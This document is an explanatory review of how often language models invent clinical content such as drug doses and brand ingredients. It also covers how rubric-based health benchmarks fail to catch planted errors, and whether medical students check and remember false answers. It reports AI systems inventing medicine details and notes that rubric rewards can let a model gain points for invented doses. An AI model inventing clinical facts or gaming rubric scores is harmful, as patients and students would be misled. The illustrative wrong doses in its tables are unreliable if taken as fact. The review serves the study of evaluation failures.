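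None of the 66 trials in the review measured how students later treated patients, and only five retested students later, after three months at most. There is even less evidence on drug doses. *AI Tools for Teaching the Safe Administration of Medications in Nursing* found only two eligible studies, and neither counted real medication errors. A student's exam score can rise even if the student has also learned two or three false doses, because an exam tests only a small part of what students learn. Roark and colleagues did not formally check their tool for hallucinations.

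### From qualified doctors to novices

The NOHARM results might seem to support AI use by novices even more than by doctors. If leading models outscore physicians who have AI assistance, a student who copied a model's plan word for word would also outscore those physicians.

But a doctor had written each of the questions in NOHARM and had already picked out most of the findings that mattered. A student has to pick out those findings before asking a question. Gringras cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which people who used language models for medical advice did no better than a control group, although the models identified the condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone.

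Users also have to decide which advice to follow. In the Kenyan trial, experts considered more than 90% of the model's serious warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but judged the clinical officers' decisions to follow or ignore them justified in only 28% of cases. Experienced staff lose some of the benefit when they ignore good advice. Novices may be more likely to accept bad advice because of automation bias. Even the best system in NOHARM could have caused severe harm in about three cases in 100, and students most need the knowledge to disagree in those cases.

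Copying a good plan also teaches very little. AMBOSS, which sells study and reference software to medical students and doctors, advertises that it ranked first on NOHARM. In the same announcement, it warns against "failing to develop core clinical skills". A tool can improve a student's answers while leaving the student less able to produce good ones unaided. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, conclude that language-model tutors can improve learning, but that this depends on how the teaching is structured and how actively students take part.

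### Errors that users share

Shared errors weaken double checks, and they can do so even when the model is more accurate on average than the sources it replaces. Suppose that doctors who learn from many different sources each have a 5% chance of believing a wrong dose for a given drug. Doctors who all learn from one model have only a 2% chance, but they are all wrong about the same drugs. If one doctor prescribes and another checks, both will be wrong 2% of the time when they learned from the model, but only 0.25% of the time when they learned from different sources and their errors are independent.

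| | Varied sources | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor is wrong | 5% | 2% |
| Both doctors are wrong | 5% × 5% = 0.25% | 2% |

With the shared model, each doctor is wrong less than half as often, but both are wrong at the same time eight times as often. Economists have studied the general problem as "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing that decision-makers who share one accurate rule can do worse overall than independent ones who each make more mistakes.

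The example assumes that the model gives everyone the same wrong answer, which is more realistic for its consistent errors than for obscure facts on which its answers vary. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far copies of a model fail together. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.68, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

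n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Ten copies of the model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent judges.

Checking one model's answers with a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong options also tempt people. But the more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A second chatbot may therefore become a poorer check on the remaining errors as models improve.

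A second model still helps. Wu and colleagues found that review by a different company's model improved scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review. Textbooks can also spread shared errors, since a misprint in a standard textbook reaches every student who uses it. A developer can correct a model's shared error for everyone at once, whereas scattered human errors need correcting one by one, although the correction does not reach students who have already memorised the wrong dose.

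## How often current systems invent clinical content, and whether tests notice

The harm invented doses could do through teaching depends on how often models produce them. Published rates of false clinical content run from under 10% to over 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and in what the researchers counted, and only part from differences between models. It is also doubtful that the usual tests would detect a wrong dose.

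### False details in the prompt

The highest figures come from studies that put the falsehood into the question. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, tested six language models on 300 physician-validated patient cases they had written, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They gave the models each case in a short and a long version, with and without a prompt intended to reduce errors, and at different settings for how randomly the models chose tokens. At worst, a model repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 82% of its answers.

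*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes this one as unlike real-world use because it depends on intentional misrepresentation. That is a fair criticism if the user is a doctor with an accurate patient record, but students can create the same conditions by accident. A student who half remembers a lecture may ask how to treat a syndrome whose name they have garbled, and a model that accepts the name will produce a treatment for it. The 82% is therefore some evidence of what can follow a false premise, but it doesn't measure how often students start from one.

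Models differ a great deal in how often they accept fabricated medical statements. In another study, reported in heise online's *Medical False Statements*, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of them, and some models, including the small Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. MediPhi, a model built for medicine, accepted none, but it also refused to answer almost everything else.

### Medical questions and textbook passages

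*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on seven medical tasks, counting any misleading medical content as a hallucination. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models specialised in medicine.

The two groups differ in more than medical training, so the comparison doesn't show that such training makes models worse. The specialised models in the first version of the study included Meditron and Med-Alpaca, which date from 2023, while the general ones included the much newer o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison between Google's Gemma 3 and MedGemma, a medical version of the same size. On a scale from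 0 to 1, MedGemma scored 0.24, Gemma 3 scored 0.20 and a smaller general model from OpenAI scored 0.33. Medical training seems to have helped a little, but the choice of underlying model mattered more.

Kim and colleagues also attribute 64–72% of the hallucinations they analysed to faulty reasoning, mainly about causes and the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge. Heydari and Sadat Alavi advise caution because the finding comes from one study and one dataset. The choice of tasks may also have raised the share of reasoning errors. Physicians marked answers about published case reports, in which the model had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results or suggest a diagnosis. The case report supplies most of the facts for these tasks, so the model can go wrong mainly in its reasoning. A question about an infant dose, asked without any document, depends much more on what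 the model has learned.

Giving a model the source document doesn't prevent false content either. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, March 2026) reports an experiment that resembles a lecturer's use of a model to prepare a quiz. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama one passage at a time from medical textbooks and told it to write a question and answer based on it. Medically trained annotators judged 1,090 of the 5,543 pairs (19.7%) to be hallucinated.

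This rate probably overstates how often facts were invented, because the definition also covers irrelevant answers and failures to follow instructions. Fewer than half the pairs had a second annotator. The annotators' "plausibility" ratings measured how relevant each item was to general practice. The paper reports that 98.8% of the answers received the top mark, but we can't tell from this figure how convincing the errors were.

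The same researchers put their questions to eight models and asked clinicians to judge the answers. The models made errors on two kinds of question that are common in pharmacology exams. Reversing a question, for example by asking which tuberculosis drug is *not* safe for a patient with HIV, produced 6–9% more hallucinations. When asked to list the conditions that rule out metformin, a diabetes drug, six of the eight models left out real ones or added unsupported ones.

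### Reviews of real patients' medicines

Most research uses invented cases or exam questions, but Normand and colleagues used the health records of 277 adults in north-west England. They asked gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download and run, to find problems with each patient's medicines and propose what to do about them. The model had no access to a formulary or guidelines. An experienced clinician judged the results.

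The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem. But it got everything right, including the proposed action, for only 130 of the 277 patients (47%). The researchers identified 178 failures in the other cases and classified 25 of them (14%) as factual errors. The remaining 86% were errors of judgement or context, such as recommending that a frail 80-year-old restart four heart medicines she had stopped nine months earlier.

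Some of the factual errors are fabrications in the strict sense. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, which prevents angina. The model implied in one patient's review that it contained clopidogrel, which stops blood clotting, in another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and in a third that it was an opioid. A check for agreement across repeated answers might well have caught this error, since the answers varied so much. But anyone reading a single patient's review would have seen only one of the three claims.

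For 11 other patients, the model was right that a cut-off existed but used a number that contradicted UK guidelines. It also treated creams and gels as if they carried the same risks as tablets of the same drug, although much less of the drug reaches the bloodstream through the skin.

The 14% is a share of failures, so it would rise if the model's judgement improved and its knowledge stayed the same. The rate of factual error per patient was 9%, but this isn't the rate for typical patients, because the researchers deliberately included many with complex needs.

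The category of factual errors is also narrower than a teacher would want. In four patients, the model advised stopping a medicine at once when the dose should come down gradually. Normand and colleagues class this as "process blindness", a failure to think through the steps of a change, but a student who memorised the advice would have learned a wrong protocol. In several other cases the model missed that a patient on methotrexate lacked folic acid, which the researchers class as overconfidence. A different classification could easily have doubled the share of factual errors, though most errors would still be errors of judgement.

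The clinician estimated that, if someone had followed the advice without checking it, 48% of the failures would have caused no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm, and none was likely to cause death. Normand and colleagues point out that changes to long-term medicines carry less risk of catastrophic harm than emergency treatment does. The clinician saw the model's answers before forming a view of each case, so they were probably more likely to agree with the model and may have missed some false statements.

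### Prescriptions and consultation notes

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, September 2026) tested the most recent models in these studies on a narrower skill, converting handwritten prescriptions into structured records. Four models each read 200 prescriptions from clinics in India three times, for 600 readings per model. A program compared every field with a version that people had prepared. The table shows how often the models added something false about a medicine and what they did with fields the doctor had left blank.

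| Model | Invented medicine details in 600 readings | Average per reading | Blank fields filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 0.92 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 0.88 | 17% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 0.74 | 9% |

An "invented medicine detail" is either a drug that isn't on the prescription or a wrong active ingredient for one that is. Wrong ingredients were more common. Indian doctors usually write only the brand name, so the model has to supply the active ingredient itself, as gpt-oss-120b had to for Monomil XL. A prescription may list several medicines, so an average of one false detail per reading does not mean every medicine was wrong.

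These counts don't include wrong doses, because the medicine table has columns for frequency and duration but none for strength. If a model read "50" as "500", the error would not be counted. The results also combine errors from misread handwriting with errors from poor knowledge of pharmacology, and a student who types a question avoids the first kind. Still, the brand-name errors are good evidence that models from 2026 invent facts about medicines when a form has a space for them.

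Here too, restraint came with omissions. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 invented the least but also skipped 14% of the legible fields, more than any other model.

Summaries of consultations are a useful contrast because the model has a transcript and doesn't need to supply medical facts. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to assess hallucinations and omissions in model-written notes. Normand and colleagues report that the hallucinations were far more likely than the omissions to be clinically significant. This is compatible with NOHARM, where most severe errors were omissions, because a note can leave out many remarks that don't matter, but a treatment plan can't safely leave out a critical test. A note that adds a diagnosis or drug the patient never mentioned will often affect later care.

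### Comparing the rates

The studies used different models and counted different things, as the table shows. The rates for Kim and colleagues are the median shares of answers that contained a hallucination.

| Study | Models | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, 2025 | Six models | Answers that repeat or build on a planted false detail | Up to 82% |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 11 models | Answers with misleading medical content | 23% general, 49% medical |
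| Colelough and colleagues, March 2026 | Llama, 70 billion weights | Question-and-answer pairs | 19.7% |
| Normand and colleagues, December 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Patients with a factual error in their review | 9% |
| Somil and colleagues, September 2026 | Four models from 2026 | Invented medicine details per prescription reading | 0.74–1.00 |

How researchers choose the questions can matter more than which model they test. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* includes 131 prompts that a physician had filtered until every one made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 hallucinate. The set can show whether newer models have overcome old weaknesses, but the older models' hallucination rate on it is 100% by design. Lu, Liu and colleagues, in *MHB*, similarly built their test from long consultations and dense case reports, and the models they tried hallucinated at rates from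 29.1% to 59.0%.

All the models in the first four rows are out of date. Even the four in RxScribe Bench are older than Claude Fable 5.2, which made well under half as many errors on AA-Omniscience as the leading model of a year earlier. If models' medical knowledge has improved at a similar pace, the older rates overstate how often a current assistant would be wrong about a common drug. The older results are a better guide to the kinds of error that occur, and RxScribe Bench suggests that at least one of these, misidentifying a brand, still occurred in 2026.

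A teacher would want to know how often a student who looks up a dose gets an invented one, and none of these rates measures that. The closest figure comes from the outpatient prescription study, in which a model gave wrong dosing advice 19 times in 213 prescriptions. The model ran on local computers, and its task was to find faults in prescriptions, so it could raise a false alarm about every dose it checked.

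### What a rubric can miss

Developers rarely quote these figures when they describe a model as safe or accurate for health questions. They are more likely to quote a benchmark such as HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It consists of about 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians contributed to it. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, compared with 32% for the earlier GPT-4o.

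Suppose a parent asks how to treat a fever in a 12 kg child. This invented rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Answer with 15 mg/kg of paracetamol | Same answer with 150 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests paracetamol | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends fluids | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains when to seek urgent care | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 15 ÷ 15 = 100% | 15 ÷ 15 = 100% |

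Both answers get full marks, although one contains a tenfold overdose. A fifth criterion such as "gives an appropriate dose" would help only if the grading model could identify the right dose. "Gives 15 mg/kg" would work much better, but the physician who writes the rubric has to think of such a criterion in advance for every drug that an answer might mention.

### One planted error at a time

In *When Rubrics Fail* (September 2026), Farrow, Li and colleagues tested whether real rubrics have this blind spot. They took o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and made altered copies, each with a single error of a known type. If an altered copy received the same score as the original, the rubric had missed the error.

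They defined 13 types of error from the medical literature and revised the list with a panel of clinicians. Two models first identified which types could apply to a given answer, since a dosing error, for example, needs an answer that mentions a drug. Another model then inserted the error. A program checked that the edit was small; for a wrong dose, it could remove at most six tokens and add at most six. A further model checked that the error was the right type, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. This produced 1,921 pairs of answers from 458 questions.

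To find out whether the errors mattered, the researchers recruited 12 reviewers: five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two reviewers examined each of 117 pairs, nine for each type of error. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error, including fabricated evidence and unwarranted confidence, that may mislead a reader without altering the recommended treatment. Agreement was strong that wrong doses and thresholds mattered.

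GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader, then scored both answers in each pair. The original scored higher in 31.1% of pairs and the altered copy in 11.2%. In the other 57.7%, the scores were identical. Farrow and colleagues summarise this as a paired version of AUROC, which counts each tie as half a success:

0.311 + (0.577 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.599

Two other benchmarks scored closer to 0.5, which is no better than chance. LiveMedBench, a regularly updated benchmark, scored 0.544. HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks from practising clinicians, has only about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench. It scored 0.516, with ties in 89% of pairs.

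The next table shows the HealthBench results by type of error. The last column gives the share of altered answers whose rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered fact.

| Planted error | Same score | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient who needs care to wait | 24% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 34% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Drug that is unsafe for this patient | 39% | 0.761 | 47% |
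| Sends a minor problem to emergency care | 42% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Leaves out a critical step | 56% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 56% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Applies evidence too broadly | 70% | 0.552 | 64% |
| Wrong dose, frequency or schedule | 69% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Unwarranted confidence | 73% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Extra diagnosis without support | 67% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold or target | 72% | 0.518 | 88% |
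| Invented study, statistic or guideline | 66% | 0.516 | 95% |
| Fails to ask for information (six pairs) | 67% | 0.335 | 33% |

Rubrics do fairly well on errors that a physician can foresee. Anyone who writes a question about chest pain will include a criterion about seeking urgent care. Nobody can list every wrong dose or guideline that a model might invent, so these errors mostly fall outside the rubric. The results for wrong doses, thresholds and invented evidence were not statistically distinguishable from chance.

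Even when the rubric had a criterion for the altered dose, that criterion alone achieved only 0.616. It may have mentioned the drug without giving the correct figure, as "gives an appropriate dose" would. Adding more criteria did not solve the problem either. Longer rubrics produced fewer ties on HealthBench, but a growing share of the broken ties favoured the altered answer.

The grading model's inconsistency is part of the reason. When the researchers graded all the pairs again on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of them, although the overall result stayed nearly the same. They also tried two other graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, on another set of altered HealthBench answers, and a tie was the most common outcome with each. A better grader is therefore unlikely to fix the problem if the rubric contains nothing for it to check.

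### Checking for errors directly

The simplest remedy is to tell the grader which errors to look for. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 error types into a criterion with a penalty and graded the HealthBench answers again. The dosing criterion caught only 31% of the wrong doses and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the original answers. The threshold criterion caught 17%.

The criterion for invented evidence had a much higher detection rate, 91%, but much of that evidently came from the grader's general tendency to reject added citations. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader called 29 of them fabricated, in one case giving as its reason that 2026 was in the future. It also rejected eight of ten real studies from before 2024.

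The other approach is to check an answer against outside sources. In this experiment, GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, turned each claim into a Google search and decided whether the results supported it. The researchers tried this on 380 pairs that had received identical rubric scores, excluding errors of omission because they leave no claim to search for. The system picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those as unsupported, so it caught about 78% overall. It caught 30 of the 36 wrong doses.

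It also flagged the original text in 55.3% of cases. For doses, it did so in 20 of 36 cases. Suppose an assistant makes 100 statements about doses and ten are wrong. At these rates, the check would flag about eight of the wrong statements and 50 of the 90 correct ones. Only about one flag in seven would point to a real error, and a lecturer who had to look up all 58 flagged statements might as well look up all 100.

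The check may have performed somewhat better than these results suggest, because nobody had verified o3's original answers and some of the flags may have been justified. A formulary would also be a more reliable source than a general web search. Farrow and colleagues considered MedScore, a method that checks claims against medical literature, but it split each answer into about 170 claims and would have exceeded their budget. They regard their own check as a prototype.

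### What a good score leaves open

The main limitation of the rubric study is that the researchers planted the errors. A model that gets a dose wrong by itself may make other mistakes in the same answer, and the rubric might penalise those. The planted errors were also minimal edits to otherwise good text, which are hard for any grader to catch. But a student would also find a wrong dose hardest to spot in an otherwise sound answer. The study measures how often rubrics detect errors that are present, and does not estimate how often o3 or any other model makes them.

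The rise from 32% to 60% on HealthBench means that o3's answers met far more of the physicians' criteria, many of which matter a good deal to patients. But the score could have risen this much even if o3 had become no better at doses, or slightly worse. To claim that a model gives safe doses, a developer needs a test that compares each dose, route and frequency with a known correct value, much as RxScribe Bench compares the fields of a prescription. Such a test takes more work than a general rubric but doesn't require anyone to predict the model's mistakes.

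Rubrics also affect how models behave, because some developers now use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Farrow and colleagues cite evidence that this can make answers more complete but less factually accurate. Kalai and colleagues criticized ordinary benchmarks for penalizing a wrong answer no more than an admission of ignorance. Likewise, under a rubric that doesn't mention the dose, a model loses no points for inventing one, and may gain points if a criterion asks for specific advice.

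## Whether learners notice false clinical content and remember it

If the developer's tests and the lecturer both miss a wrong dose, the student who reads it may still catch it. The dose does lasting damage only if the student doesn't check it, doesn't recognise the error, and still remembers the figure when a patient needs treatment. Surveys cover whether students check, and experiments cover reasonably well whether they recognise errors. Much less is known about whether they remember false clinical facts, because psychologists have mostly studied memory for general knowledge and invented stories.

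### How often students check

Students in the health professions use chatbots routinely. In *Large language model use in dental education*, a survey of 454 final-year dental students in five countries, 29% used a language model daily and another 39% several times a week. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that, of 435 students in Saudi Arabia, 82% used a language model for clearer explanations of what they were studying and 52% used one when their textbooks did not cover a subject well enough. The second use is risky because models were probably trained on little text about those subjects too.

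Many medical students check ChatGPT's answers only some of the time. For *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, Xu, Speakman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 177 US medical students in late 2024, of whom 157 had used ChatGPT. More than a third of these users had reviewed pharmacological information with it. Nearly half cross-checked its answers half the time or less, and only one in five did so almost always. The researchers put the response rate at about 2.3%, so the figures may not represent US medical students in general.

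Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues (2026) found even less checking in *The Verification Gap*, a survey of 373 medical students, doctors and faculty in Pakistan about their academic and research work. Of the medical students, 74% usually did not verify AI output before using it, compared with 46% of residents (doctors in specialist training). The wording may have inflated these figures, because the answer option for not verifying also mentioned using AI to save time and effort.

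Finding errors in AI output does not necessarily make people check it. Of the 373 respondents in the same survey, 320 had confirmed that some AI output was wrong or fabricated and said this had changed how they used AI, yet 221 usually did not verify output. Even if those 221 included all 53 respondents outside the first group, at least 168 (45% of the total) had found errors and changed how they used AI but still usually did not verify.

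Alazzawi and Lam (2026) interviewed 15 students at two medical schools for *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*. All 15 used ChatGPT to summarise topics, 13 used it in place of a search engine, and all 15 could recall answers that were wrong or out of date. Nine found it hard to trust an answer without some prior knowledge of the subject, and more junior students had particular trouble spotting errors. One student had stopped using ChatGPT for fear of "learning the wrong things".

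Nine of the 15 also considered ChatGPT inadequate for questions about guidelines and preferred official sources such as NICE, which publishes treatment guidelines for England. Qualified trainees seem similarly cautious. *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine*, a survey of 2,850 resident physicians, found that only 9–13% of those who used generative AI made it their main resource, depending on the task. Textbooks were still the most common choice.

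Trainees therefore probably take protocols straight from a chatbot less often than overall usage figures suggest. But a chatbot can also give a dose when answering a broader question, such as a request to summarise asthma treatment, and a student may not think of that as looking up a guideline.

### Spotting a wrong answer

Students who do stop to judge an answer often misjudge it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, gave 137 trainee general practitioners in China a set of exam answers from ChatGPT-4o, half of them right and half wrong. They worked in group sessions so that they could not look anything up. The trainees typically accepted 86% of the right answers, but also 74% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 55%, compared with the 50% they would have scored by accepting every answer. They did worst on clinical cases, where ChatGPT-4o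 also made the most errors.

Medical students did about as well in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (2025), where a median of 56% evaluated a model's output correctly. In *Distinguishing fact from fiction*, only 20% of second-year economics and management students identified the hallucinations in an AI-written answer, although the exercise counted towards their marks.

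Learners often fail to report false content even when they can check other sources. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make particular factual errors. The 177 learners had an online textbook and search engines, and they could earn a small bonus by reporting errors. On average, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting one, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who encountered none. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

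Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This doesn't work well for beginners, who may know too little to notice a conflict. It also fails when a wrong dose fits the pattern of related drugs.

An experiment with maths problems had a more encouraging result. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. Three groups received language model feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, and the fourth received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved significantly more than those who received none. They also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

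However, feedback that was wrong half the time was not significantly better than no feedback. This condition is closer to ordinary use, in which true and false statements are mixed. A sceptical learner can also test a maths explanation by working through the problem, but usually can't work out the dose of an unfamiliar drug.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of feedback on statistics exams, also distinguishes obvious errors from convincing ones. In one example, the model's feedback mentioned birds and fishes when the question was about dogs and cats. Students who confidently notice an error may even learn from the extra time they spend on the question. The paper describes convincing but wrong explanations as more worrying in the long term, though the study did not test their effect on students.

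### Wrong advice and clinical experience

Qualified doctors also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

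The effect of each error was probably larger, since only half the cases contained one. If performance on the other three cases was unaffected, physicians scored about 28 points lower, on average, on each flawed case. That average includes physicians who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did make this comparison, and wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to well below the unaided level. The trial in Pakistan also had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, so we don't know whether the 20 hours of training helped.

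Experience gives some protection against false suggestions. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled too but not how often this happens in practice.

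Radiography students showed a similar pattern in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*.

| Change in accuracy after AI feedback | Students | All participants |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +13.0 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.8 points |

Students gained as much from good advice as the whole group but lost twice as much from bad advice. The gap between students and more experienced participants must be larger than this comparison shows, because the whole group includes the students. Students' accuracy still rose by 4.4 points across all the images. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more advanced training strongly protected radiology residents against automation bias, but with only 20 residents, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

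*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. These students also benefited on balance, with accuracy improving for 65 and worsening for 26. The students with the weakest first attempts benefited most. Both those who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they didn't seem able to tell good influence from bad. Every student used the chatbot, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt alone.

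These results favour giving students access to AI if the goal is average accuracy. They are less reassuring about rare but severe errors, because the students who gain most from correct advice may also be the least able to reject a dangerous dose. Replacing the chatbot with a person might not solve this problem. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

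Omissions can also mislead. Sánchez describes a study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined images with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. The study was small, but it suggests that people may search less carefully when a tool flags nothing.

### What memory research predicts

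Three findings from the psychology of learning bear on what happens after a student accepts a false dose.

Some evidence on whether learners remember false content comes from multiple-choice tests, which show students several false options for every true one. Taking such a test usually improves later memory, because retrieving an answer strengthens the memory of it. But students sometimes later recall a false option as a fact, especially if they chose it in the test. Showing them the right answers afterwards makes this much less likely.

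Information can also keep affecting people's reasoning after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a classic experiment, people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard was empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still referred to the paint when they explained the fire. A correction works better if it also offers another cause.

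Confidence can make an error easier to correct. In experiments on the hypercorrection effect, people answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence, see the right answers and later take the test again. They are more likely to correct errors they had felt sure about than errors they made while guessing, probably because the surprise makes them pay attention. But if they later forget the right answer, they tend to repeat the error they had felt sure about.

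Suppose a student has learned from a chatbot that the regular paracetamol dose for a child is 30 mg/kg, twice the correct figure. The predictions in this table are inferences, because the experiments did not involve drug doses.

| Finding | If nobody corrects the dose | If someone corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| False options in tests | The student may later recall 30 mg/kg as something the course taught | Feedback that gives the right dose should remove most of the effect |
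| Continued influence | The student keeps using the figure to judge other doses | The student may still find a double dose reasonable, unless the correction explains that 30 mg/kg is only a starting dose |
| Confident errors | The student sees no need to look the dose up | Surprise should help the right dose stick, but the old figure may return if the student forgets it |

Whether learners retain a false claim depends heavily on whether it is corrected. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an experiment on tutoring with language models, treats practice with simple corrections as a baseline that should itself produce substantial learning. A student who asks a chatbot a question in private gets no correction unless they check the answer or a teacher later covers it. An exam with a false answer key is worse, because students learn the error from its feedback. Flashcards may be worse still,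 since a student who reviews a false dose for weeks strengthens the memory each time.

Students forget much of what they read only once, true or false. This offers some protection, because a doctor who remembers no dose will have to look it up. In *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), a three-day experiment with university students, chatbots helped them learn key concepts about as well as traditional sources did, but books were better for long-term retention. If students forget chatbot material faster, they may forget its errors faster too.

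An experiment on eyewitness memory suggests the opposite. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), participants answered misleading questions about a robbery. When a generative chatbot asked the questions and reinforced wrong answers, 36.4% of responses were false memories, compared with 21.6% for a questionnaire. A week later the chatbot figure was 36.8%, so the false memories had not faded. But the researchers had designed the chatbot to mislead, and remembering an event is different from learning a fact.

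### The missing test of retention

The scoping review by Heydari and Sadat Alavi, published in November 2026, suggests that little direct evidence exists. They started with 2,051 records, assessed 69 reports in full and kept 21 sources, only five of them empirical. Those five evaluated general and medical AI models on clinical tasks, eight AI systems on pharmacy problems, a retrieval system for urology, a model for medical images, and a group of cooperating models that supported independent study. None of the five measured what trainees retained. The study-support project was closest to the subject, but it did not test the system in real use.

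The review's coverage of research on learners is incomplete. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with 137 trainees appears in its introduction but not among the five empirical studies. Heydari and Sadat Alavi also searched for work on hallucinations in medicine and health care, which would miss most research on memory. Still, none of the experiments with students or doctors described above tested whether participants later remembered a false clinical fact from a language model.

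Researchers could run such a test fairly easily. They could use a chatbot to teach students the doses of invented drugs, plant a few errors, correct half of them and test everyone several months later. No patient would be at risk, because the drugs would not exist.

### Never-skilling

AI can also harm a trainee's development even when all its answers are correct. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes three risks to clinicians' skills and credits the terms to Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is losing an ability. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because AI does the thinking that would normally build it. Mis-skilling is learning something distorted from wrong or biased output, as when a student memorises a false dose.

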